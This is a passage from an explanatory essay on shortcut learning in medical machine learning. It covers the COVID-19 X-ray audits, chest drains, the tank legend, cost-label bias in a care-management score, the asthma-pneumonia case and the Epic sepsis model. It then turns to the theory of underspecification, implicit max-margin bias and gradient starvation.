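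DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between an image positive for COVID-19 and a negative one. With the positive image's marker, the network's odds of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect, so the marker itself mattered. In the positive image, the odds in favour of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000 to 1 to about 79 to 1. The network would still have classified that image as positive, so it must have been using something else as well.

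The other cues included the position of the patient's shoulders, which tended to be higher in the frame in positive images. The networks had probably also learned something about the disease. The researchers trained a separate system to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, in ways that fit what radiologists look for.

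DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that about half of it disappeared on the external test, and that some of the rest could come from shortcuts present in both datasets, such as the difference in shoulder position. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on the lungs.

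DeGrave and his colleagues audited hundreds of versions of a representative classifier they had designed, rather than the classifiers other teams had published. Those teams had mostly released instructions and not the trained networks, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The audit shows that the usual method readily produces the fault, but it can't show that every network built with a similar method has it.

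### Chest drains and shortcuts that work everywhere

Testing a network on scans from other hospitals can fail to reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. The standard example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues note that drains are frequent in the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax, so a network could learn to find the tube instead of the collapsed lung, which can be much harder to see.

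Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so such a network could do well in external tests. But patients arriving at an emergency department don't have a drain, because nobody has diagnosed them yet. The network would be least reliable for these patients, even though they are the people a diagnostic tool is supposed to help.

Splitting the test set by the cue can reveal this. The figures below are invented.

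| Test images | Number | Flagged as collapsed lung | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All collapsed lungs | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 8,700 | 435 | 5% |
| All without a collapsed lung | 9,000 | 675 | 7.5% |

Overall, this network has a respectable-looking sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 92.5%, but it misses 120 of the 200 collapsed lungs among untreated patients. The overall sensitivity hides this because treated patients make up four-fifths of the cases. Another hospital with the same mix of patients would get the same reassuring figure.

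Doctors may be more likely to put drains in people with large collapses, which are easier to see, so the difference between 95% and 40% doesn't prove that the network relies on the drain. Some patients have a drain but no collapsed lung, perhaps because the treatment has worked. The network flags 80% of them, compared with 5% of patients with neither, and the size of a collapse can't explain that difference. Editing the drain out of the images would be a more direct test, as with the coloured patches in the skin study.

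Making this table requires somebody to record which images contain a drain, because the original labels only record the diagnosis.

### How common is it?

These studies show that the fault is easy to produce, but they don't measure how common it is in systems in use. Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in three of five comparisons. Those comparisons involved three networks with the same design, and the researchers chose hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, so the result can't be taken to mean that 60% of medical networks use shortcuts.

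The failure of many COVID-19 projects suggests that shortcut learning may be common. Scientists built thousands of AI systems to find the disease in X-rays and CT scans in 2020, according to Physics World. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, done a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. But a model can also be unfit for use because the study was too small or its methods were poorly described, so we can't tell how many models learned shortcuts from the number that were unfit.

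*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes another approach, which is to check datasets using networks that respond only to a particular cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can distinguish positive images from negative ones, a model could use that cue as a shortcut. Of four COVID-19 datasets, one had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast. Computer scientists had assembled that dataset, while medical professionals had curated the three that passed.

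The one-in-four result covers only two kinds of cue in four datasets. One of the datasets that passed, BIMCV, comes from a Spanish project that also supplied the positive images for the second dataset in the COVID-19 audit. Networks did learn shortcuts from that second dataset, but the results don't conflict, because it combined those images with negative ones from a different collection. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the whole dataset, including which images a team combines.

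*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods on three sets of images, including chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was the potential shortcut. The networks' reliance on shortcuts also varied with how closely the cue and the diagnosis were linked in training. Results from Zech's five collections are consistent with this. There may be no single rate for the fault, since the same kind of network can be sound on one dataset and rely heavily on a shortcut in another.

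Known cases can't establish how common the fault is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe such failures as common in medical tasks and cite five papers, including Zech's and a 2020 paper by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. But nobody knows how many systems researchers examined and found to be sound. Dramatic failures are more interesting to publish than uneventful checks, which makes the fault look more common than it is. Many cases may also remain undiscovered, because outsiders can rarely audit a product whose training images are private, and a shortcut that works at every hospital may never cause a noticeable drop in performance.

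Counting the products that have never been tested externally would show how many lack evidence, but not how many have the fault, since some may be fine. To estimate how common the fault is, researchers would need to test a random sample of systems in use at several sites, with images grouped by the likely cues or edited to change them. These tests would still miss cues that nobody thought to check, which the section on audits discusses.

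### The tank that probably never fooled anyone

For decades, the best-known example of this fault was a story about tanks. In the story, the army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it works perfectly on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Somebody then realises that the network has learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

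*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, concludes that the tank story probably never happened. Branwen collected many versions and found no original source for any of them. The details also vary. In a 1992 version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks appeared on sunny days, while in others they appeared on cloudy ones. Some versions are set in the 1960s, others in the 1980s or during the Gulf War.

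The tank story probably began with a question at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk from about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the talk may have described work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their group was already using a processing step that removed overall brightness, so their system probably couldn't have made this mistake. The army then classified the final reports, which may be why nobody corrected the story.

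The historical case against the story is convincing. The story has no known evidence behind it, and Fredkin's question explains how it could have started, although a classified failure is still possible.

Branwen also argues that the danger is real but exaggerated. If it were serious and common, he says, people should be able to list plenty of deployed systems that it had made useless, without resorting to an old legend. In one of the real examples he gives, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph insects one species at a time, in vials of alcohol, and the classifier learned to recognise the pattern of bubbles. A heat map exposed the mistake, which fits Branwen's view that ordinary checks usually catch such mistakes.

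He is right that networks rarely become useless on new data. In a 2011 study he cites, a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% when the researchers tested it on another set of photographs. The X-ray networks also stayed above chance, with external AUCs from 0.64 to 0.82. But a medical tool can do harm without being useless, and a hospital that bought a product because of its AUC of 0.995 would have a serious problem if it got only 0.70.

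The lack of known failures in deployed systems is weaker evidence, because of the selection problem. Branwen suggests that the fault tends to correct itself, since a system's mistakes become new training examples. That works only if somebody finds the right answer and sends it to the developers. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient may get the correct diagnosis elsewhere, and the developers may never hear about it.

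His technical reasons apply best to the tank story itself. Writing about the networks of 2017, he points out that developers usually start with a network already trained on many varied photographs. This training teaches it to look for edges and shapes, so he considers it unlikely to rely on brightness alone. Zech's and DeGrave's teams both started with networks of this kind, but the networks still learned shortcuts. Such training offers little protection against shortcuts based on letters and metal tokens, because these have edges and shapes too.

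Branwen also doubts that the ink and rulers in skin photographs are necessarily a problem. Dermatologists will go on measuring the lesions that worry them, so a ruler may remain a useful clue. The problem with relying on such clues is clear from chest drains, which will go on predicting a collapsed lung for as long as doctors use them, but only in patients who have already been diagnosed.

He worries more about a system that learns exactly what its training signal rewards when the signal itself is wrong, because more representative data can't fix that. The pneumonia study has a mild version of this problem. Its labels recorded what radiologists had written about the images, but doctors diagnose pneumonia from the patient's symptoms as well as the X-ray, as Zech and colleagues point out. A network could therefore reproduce the labels perfectly at every hospital and still not be diagnosing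 pneumonia.

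## Risk scores trained on a stand-in for what was wanted

A network that perfectly reproduced radiologists' reports would still track something close to pneumonia. Developers have trained other medical software on labels much further from the software's purpose.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose candidates. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital. A news report in the AI Incident Database names the developer as Optum. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained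 to predict.

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

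Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar healthcare costs. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness separately by linking the scores to the hospital's electronic health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

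A count of diagnoses shares some of the weakness of a spending record, because people must see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the sample had more illnesses on average but made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate the gap. The researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on what a doctor chooses to record. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

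The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could all contribute, but their data don't separate these causes.

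### Why a perfect forecast can choose the wrong people

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill, but group B gets less care. Each chronic condition therefore costs $3,000 a year in group A and $2,000 in group B.

| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | 200 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
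| 2 | 700 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

A model predicts all these costs to the dollar, and the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. This admits 300 people from group A and 100 from group B. At a score of exactly $12,000, people from group A have four conditions and those from group B have six. Another 200 people in group B have four conditions and are not admitted. Checking the predictions against actual costs would reveal no errors in either group.

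The model doesn't need group membership as an input, because last year's spending reveals it. For the same reason, leaving race out of the real software's inputs couldn't solve the problem.

A less accurate model would choose patients better here. Suppose it uses only the number of conditions and predicts the average cost across both groups, which is $15,000 for six conditions and $10,000 for four. Its predictions are wrong for everyone, but they rank people correctly by illness. With the same 400 places, the hospital could take all 200 people with six conditions and draw lots among the 400 with four, and each group would get about half the places.

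### What a different label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by simulation, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what better software would achieve.

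Retraining gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way on two-thirds of their data, each with a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. One label was "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
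|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they captured, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled, from 14.1% with the first model to 26.7%. A developer who chose by cost would pick the first model. Its 14.1% is a fairer baseline than the original software's figure, because that software was trained on a national dataset instead of the hospital's own.

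The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because they kept the inputs and the training process the same, the drop is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

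### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A label can be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

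In a hypothetical example, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Asthmatics get intensive care, so only 5% of them die, but 20% would die if they were treated at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics matches past outcomes and will pass a test at any hospital that treats them the same way. If a hospital uses that prediction to send them home, 20% will die. The hospital needed to know the risk without admission, but its records show only outcomes under the care patients received.

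The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The team still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma problem, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar ones. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

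Caruana and colleagues later used 14,199 patients from the project to train a more accurate model that people could still read. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and the asthma pattern appeared in it again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients got earlier or more aggressive care too, but they want to see this investigated further before anyone edits the model.

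The evidence for the asthma explanation is mostly medical judgment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, reports that doctors on the project thought the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that asthmatics had probably gone straight into hospital. The claim that the neural networks had learned the rule is also an inference, based on a less accurate method having found it. Both claims are plausible. The team caught the fault and acted on it before the clinical trial.

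Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unedited model is correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many of its members will die given the care they normally get, and the label measures this. The same score is dangerous when a doctor uses it to decide whom to admit.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment reduces the risk of death. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the hospital stay.

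A 2021 external validation of a sepsis prediction model concluded that the model predicted the onset of sepsis poorly and that its wide adoption raised concerns about sepsis care nationally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests of the model.

One possible reason is that the model was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures, measure lactate (a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis) and start antibiotics or fluids. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because treatment had already begun. The horse Clever Hans similarly benefited from cues given by questioners who knew the answer.

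Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time. The last column shows the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
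|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Developers usually evaluate such models on scores from before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Good results on those scores don't necessarily show that a model gives early warning, because in about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before that point. On the scores from before those orders, the model did no better than chance.

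The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may overstate how much the model relied on doctors' orders. Patients' records also held less information at the earlier point, which would weaken any model. The scoring method could have contributed too, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days and had many more chances to get a high score. That could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had some ability to recognise sepsis. The result is still bad for a product meant to give early warning.

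Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said they suspected that some of the model's data reflects doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its positive effect on patients. Both could be right, because an alert that follows a doctor's suspicion might still remind busy staff to act on it, though it would then be working as a reminder rather than a prediction.

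Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of recognising sepsis, the new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

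The 2024 finding therefore doesn't carry over to the current version. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

The new version still raises many false alarms. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that occurred within the next 12 hours. The evaluation also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against relying on scores for such patients.

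The label is also imperfect, because Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given them antibiotics. Anyone whose sepsis went untreated was counted as not having it. The new version's alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made the alert correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk but note that sepsis rates at all four sites stayed in line with past rates, which makes a large effect less likely.

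The timing of the label also matters. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports that 153 clinicians, shown descriptions based on eight real cases, recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the standard definition of sepsis, which is the one Wong and colleagues used. A model could predict the label several hours ahead and still alert clinicians too late to help. Wong and colleagues partly address this by comparing alerts with what doctors did. When the new version caught a case, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors had recognized it, depending on the site.

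### Whether a label means what its users think

Social scientists use *construct validity* to mean whether a measurement captures the intended concept. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies ideas from validity theory to predictive software and proposes questions for developers to discuss before deciding whether to build a tool.

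A low error rate can't establish construct validity, because it measures only how well the model's predictions match the label. Researchers need separate evidence about the concept the label stands for, such as the laboratory results in the health score study. They also need to check whether the label's errors favour some people over others. If spending had understated everyone's illness by the same proportion, the cost model would still have ranked patients correctly.

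Chronic conditions are a better label than cost for finding the sickest patients, but the programme was meant to help people. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those who would benefit most is a question about cause and effect. Health systems avoid it by assuming that people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse, and a model trained to predict illness would still give them priority.

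### The case against predicting outcomes to make decisions

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, makes a broader case against using machine learning to predict people's futures in order to make decisions about them, as when a court uses a forecast of reoffending to decide whom to release before trial. The paper argues that several faults recur in these systems. The label often differs from what the decision-makers care about, and an accurate forecast may not show which decision would help. The people being judged may differ from those in the training data, and some outcomes are very hard to predict. Because redesigning a system often doesn't remove these faults, the paper argues that developers should have to show that its use is justified.

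The medical cases support the first two objections, but their evidence on whether redesign can help is mixed. A new label removed 84% of the measured gap in the health score, which was possible because the hospital already had a better measure of illness. No one could relabel the pneumonia data this way, because there was no record of how the asthmatics who went to intensive care would have fared at home. Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care just to collect such data would usually be unethical.

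Defenders of prediction can reply that every usable label is a proxy. No single measure exactly captures health, being a good employee, or being a danger to the public. If a hospital stops using a score, it still has to choose patients, and its doctors will rely on their own proxies. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical formulas generally predict at least as well as trained clinicians. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an article whose title states a practical advantage of software, "Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people."

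The health score study allows a limited comparison, because doctors had the final say over many patients. A statement defending the software, printed by Healthcare Finance News, called the researchers' conclusions misleading and described the cost model as one of many elements in the decision, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%, and the enrolled group would have accounted for almost twice as large a share of all active conditions.

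This suggests the doctors did little to correct the score, but it doesn't prove they chose badly. The comparison is based on chronic conditions, which are what the alternative model was trained to predict. Doctors may have known who would accept help or benefit from it, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

The pneumonia project gives more reason to trust human judgment. Doctors already considered asthma a serious risk and treated it accordingly. Because that treatment had worked, the models learned that asthma meant lower risk.

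## Why training can settle on an easier target

A model that learned the cost label or the asthma data perfectly would still have put the wrong patients first. The labels on skin photographs and chest X-rays were closer to what developers wanted, but networks still learned to use ink, coloured patches and hospital tokens. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two causes of such failures. In structural conflict, the shortcut carries real information about the label, so the best predictor on the training data uses it. In underspecification, many predictors do equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

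### When the best predictor uses the shortcut

The invented skin images from the first section can illustrate structural conflict. Rulers appear beside 90% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, and judging by the lesion alone gives the right answer 85% of the time. Suppose also that mistakes about the lesion are independent of whether a ruler is present. In 2,000 images, half of them malignant, the two clues would combine like this.

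| Lesion looks | Ruler | Malignant | Benign | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Yes | 765 | 15 | 98% |
| Malignant | No | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| Benign | Yes | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| Benign | No | 15 | 765 | 2% |

The most accurate yes-or-no rule based on these two clues is to call a lesion malignant if the image has a ruler and benign if it doesn't, which gets 1,800 images right. A lesion that looks malignant but has no ruler is probably benign in this collection, and a model that gives it a 39% chance of cancer is correct. Two million images from the same source would have the same percentages, so the extra data would only help the model learn them more precisely.

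The conflict exists because the lesion alone leaves some diagnoses uncertain, and the ruler reduces that uncertainty. If judging by the lesion were right 95% of the time, the best yes-or-no rule would follow the lesion, but the ruler would still improve the predicted probabilities. The ruler adds nothing only if the lesion settles every case. Surgical ink can help in the same way because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, the doctor who drew it may have known something the picture doesn't show. Any method that stops a model from using such a cue will lower its held-out score.

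### When many predictors tie

In many perception tasks, the relevant part of the input is almost always enough to identify the label, so a model that uses only that part can score as well as any other. But models that use something else may score just as well.

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of *risk*, a predictor's average loss on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They write F for the set of predictors a model could represent, and F∗ for those whose risk is about as low as possible. A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure from data to finished model, is underspecified if it could return many different predictors in F∗. This matters when those predictors behave differently on other data. The definition sets no cutoff for "about as low", so researchers have to judge which differences in risk are too small to count.

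Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and D = 2. The model predicts that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. More precise counts from the same early weeks couldn't distinguish the two, but a study of how long patients stay infectious could.

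D'Amour and colleagues used real data to build 1,000 genetic scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually pick one from each cluster, and each score used a different selection. The scores did about equally well on British people whose data was held back from training, but varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on the British test would hardly have helped to find one that worked for the other group.

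When a network has more adjustable weights than training examples, different settings of the weights will inevitably fit the training data equally well. In a mathematical analysis of very wide networks with a random first layer, two networks with different random layers had practically the same error on ordinary test data. A small shift in the inputs, designed to make one network fail, roughly tripled that network's error and barely affected the other's.

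More data from the same source can't break an exact tie, like the one between shape and position in the stars and moons example, because every new example fits all the tied rules. If the shortcut sometimes fails, a larger sample will include more exceptions, which can help the model learn the intended rule. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that large, varied datasets still contain systematic biases, and that shortcuts don't disappear just because a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

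The two causes can be hard to tell apart. Models trained the same way should share the same defects if the cause is structural conflict, and have different defects if training chooses arbitrarily among tied models. D'Amour and colleagues used this difference in retraining experiments, which the next section describes. Variation between retrained models is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement doesn't rule it out, because a training procedure can favor the same kind of model every time.

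### How small weights favour a shortcut

Neural networks usually learn simple functions before complicated ones, a tendency researchers call *simplicity bias*. If a shortcut and the real feature both predict the label perfectly, but the shortcut has a simpler relationship to the label, the network tends to use the shortcut.

Suppose every training input is a pair of numbers (y, 3y), where the label y is +1 or −1. The first number is the real feature and the second is the shortcut. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts +1 if the score is positive. The *margin* is the score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Many pairs of weights, including these three, give a margin of 1 on every training example. The last column shows the score for y = +1 when the shortcut changes sign and the input becomes (1, −3).

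| Weights | Length of the weights | Training margin | Score after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), real feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.33), shortcut only | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.3), the smallest possible | 0.32 | 1 | −0.8 |

The smallest weights use both features, but the shortcut supplies 0.9 of the score and the real feature only 0.1. When the shortcut's sign flips, the score becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model answers wrongly. The correct weights are about three times as long but do equally well in training.

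Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that plain gradient descent finds the same solution even when the training objective does not favour small weights. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The theorem applies to a linear model when some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss must be smooth and fall towards zero as the margin grows, with a slope that shrinks exponentially, as it does for the common logistic loss. The step size must be fixed and below a limit that depends on the data and the loss.

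Under these conditions, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights with a margin of at least 1 on every example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The weights get longer forever, but their direction approaches that of ŵ. Researchers call this the *max-margin* solution, because it puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.

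This happens because, late in training, the loss makes an example's effect on the weights shrink exponentially with its margin, so nearly all of each update comes from the examples with the smallest margins. The weights end up pointing in a direction that is a combination of those examples alone. In the small example, every step adds a multiple of (1, 3), and (0.1, 0.3) points in the same direction.

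Starting from the right answer doesn't keep training from settling on the easier target. If training begins at (1, 0) and repeatedly adds small multiples of (1, 3), the weights eventually pass (1.125, 0.375), after which the model gets flipped inputs wrong. By that point the training margin has risen from 1 to 2.25, so anyone watching the loss would see steady improvement.

### Starvation and availability

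The shortcut also slows down learning of the real feature, an effect called *gradient starvation*. With the logistic loss, an example's gradient is scaled by 0.5 when its margin is 0, but by only about 0.007 when its margin is 5. A model with only the real feature would need a weight of 5 on it to reach that margin. With the shortcut present, a model that starts from zero reaches it with a weight of 0.5 on the real feature and 1.5 on the shortcut. The real feature then has a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have, and the remaining gradient is too small to increase it quickly.

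Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a new cue that predicts it equally well.

In the example, both features predict the label perfectly, and the shortcut dominates the prediction only because its numbers are larger. If the shortcut is k times the size of the real feature, the smallest weights with a margin of 1 give a score of (1 − k²)/(1 + k²) when the shortcut is flipped. This score gives the right answer only when k is below 1. Recording the shortcut in units ten times larger would reduce k from 3 to 0.3 and correct the answer without changing how well the shortcut predicts the label.

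A feature's *predictivity* is how well it predicts the label, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) credits this distinction to Hermann and colleagues, who proposed that networks may favour an easily extracted feature over one that predicts better.

An experiment with coloured digits fits the idea that training can settle on an easier target. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit always determined the correct group, while colour matched it in only 90% of the images. But colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the raw images, compared with 16.6% for the digit group, and the networks learned colour first.

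### When the shortcut has exceptions

The small example depends on the shortcut being right for every training input, a weakness that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) illustrate with a dataset of four points in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Suppose the training data also include some inputs of the form (y, −3y), on which the shortcut is wrong. The weights must now satisfy both w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding these gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which is the correct one. With unlimited training, a single exception among a million examples would be enough to produce this solution.

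A classifier can rely on a misleading feature even when it doesn't need it. Nagarajan and colleagues attached a two-valued "colour" to handwritten digits and varied how often it matched the label in training. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly, but when the match was reversed at test time, the max-margin classifier did steadily worse as the training match rose from 50% to 100%.

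"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" traces such failures to two imbalances in the data, one geometric and one statistical. The geometric one affects even the max-margin classifier, probably because separating a few complicated examples takes smaller weights than separating thousands. If colour is enough to classify most images of digits, the classifier needs the digit's shape only for the exceptions, and its weights can stay small.

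The statistical imbalance matters because training runs for a finite number of steps. In the small example, suppose 99% of inputs are (y, 3y) and 1% are (y, −3y), and the loss is exactly exponential. If training starts from zero and takes very small steps, the shortcut's weight settles near 0.77, while the real feature's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The model gets every input in the 1% wrong until the real feature's weight passes 2.3. The weights eventually move towards the correct direction, but Soudry and colleagues show that the remaining gap typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

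Nagarajan and colleagues also show that linear models don't rely on the shortcut in simple tasks of this kind when neither imbalance is present. Their account is more useful than a general appeal to simplicity because it identifies cases where the fault should not occur.

### How far the theory reaches

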